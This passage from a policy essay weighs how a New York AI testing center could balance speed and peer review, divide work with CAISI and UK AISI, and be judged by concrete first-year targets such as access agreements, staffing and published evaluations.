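The objection that academic research is too slow is harder to answer. Bean's medical study first appeared in April 2025 and was published in a journal in February 2026, when people were already using newer models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 59 days after GLM-5.2, so a tester that waits for peer review would often describe a model that its maker has already replaced. By contrast, CAISI published its hacking assessment of GLM-5.3 in 34 days, and the joint report on Kimi K3 took a week.

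The center can have both speed and peer review. A permanent testing team could publish a short report within weeks, using a method that reviewers had already examined, while professors wrote journal articles about new methods. Some of the problems the center could study also change more slowly than models do. For example, people will probably still leave important symptoms out of their medical questions after any given version of ChatGPT is replaced.

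The greatest danger is still that a weak test reassures the public, and officials can make this worse by overselling the center. According to Hell Gate, Hochul said the researchers would use the "highest computing power anywhere outside the private sector", but US national laboratories have far larger computers. The center can reduce the risk by stating what it couldn't test in the first paragraph of each report. It should also refuse to let companies advertise its results as approval, and it shouldn't run a test unless it can say what a dangerous result would look like.

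### Dividing the work

A sensible division would leave secret threats and most pre-release tests to CAISI and UK AISI. The New York center would take consumer products, state purchases and the long-term study of altered open-weight models. All three could work on methods. CAISI and New York should both test a few of the same public models each year so that each can check the other's results.

The center does not appear to have announced such an arrangement with CAISI, UK AISI or another state. Binghamton University's notice of the November summit does not name any of the government and industry partners it invited.

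Some cooperation would need no negotiation. The center's researchers know a lot about experiments with human volunteers and could comment on CAISI's draft guide to uplift studies. They can write their tests in Inspect so either national institute could run them. A few researchers could spend a year at CAISI as guests and return with experience the center lacks.

Other states would probably gain most from sharing tests of the products they all buy. According to Zou, California reported that none of its agencies used AI in a high-risk way in 2025, despite public disputes about several programs. If another state tested a hiring tool or benefits chatbot and found serious errors, California would have a reason to review that report. The attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah set up a joint AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft in November 2025, a precedent for cooperation between states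 led by different parties. A testing network should give the companies a smaller role, because it would test their products.

### Judging the center after one year

The center starts with no published evaluations, and its first anniversary is on 10 November 2027. The targets in this table are modest for a body with $30 million for operations.

| What to look for | A reasonable first-year result | What failure would look like |
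|---|---|---|
| Signed access agreements | One major developer gives written permission for safeguard tests, and the center publishes the main terms | Announcements of "partnership" with no stated access, or a deal that lets the company block a report |
| Permanent director and full-time staff | A permanent director and at least five full-time testers | Two interim leaders with other jobs, and nobody whose main work is testing |
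| Published evaluations | Four reports that give the model version, method, number of attempts and error range | Conferences and position papers, or scores that nobody else can reproduce |
| Time from a model's release to the report | A median of under 60 days for tests of new models | Reports on models that customers have stopped using |
| Negative findings | At least one that is unwelcome to a company or a state agency, and any tests that found nothing | A record in which every result suits the governor, or in which failed tests disappear |
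| A finding used by DIGIT | A question to a company, a proposed rule or a recommendation that relies on the center's work | DIGIT makes no requests, or makes them and ignores the answers |

The staffing target should be easy to check, and missing it would be hard to excuse because engineers can start well before newly hired professors. If the center has no full-time testers by the target date, its leaders probably preferred to pay for research.

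The center has less control over getting an access agreement than over the other items. A year without one would be disappointing but not damning if the center had asked several companies and published their replies. It would be a worse sign if the center had never asked, or had delayed reports on public products to avoid upsetting a company it hoped would sign.

The number of reports could mislead, because a team can quickly produce four by running public benchmarks on four models. A better measure is whether at least one report answered a question that no company or national institute had already answered. A test of a state agency's system would meet that standard and show whether the center is willing to embarrass the government that helps fund it.

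Outsiders may find it hard to tell by November 2027 whether DIGIT has used a finding, since its first annual report isn't due until January 2028 and much of its contact with companies will be private. The center could help by publishing a list of DIGIT's requests to it, with confidential details removed. If the list were still empty after a year, it would mean that the state had set up an independent tester and an oversight office without getting them to work together.
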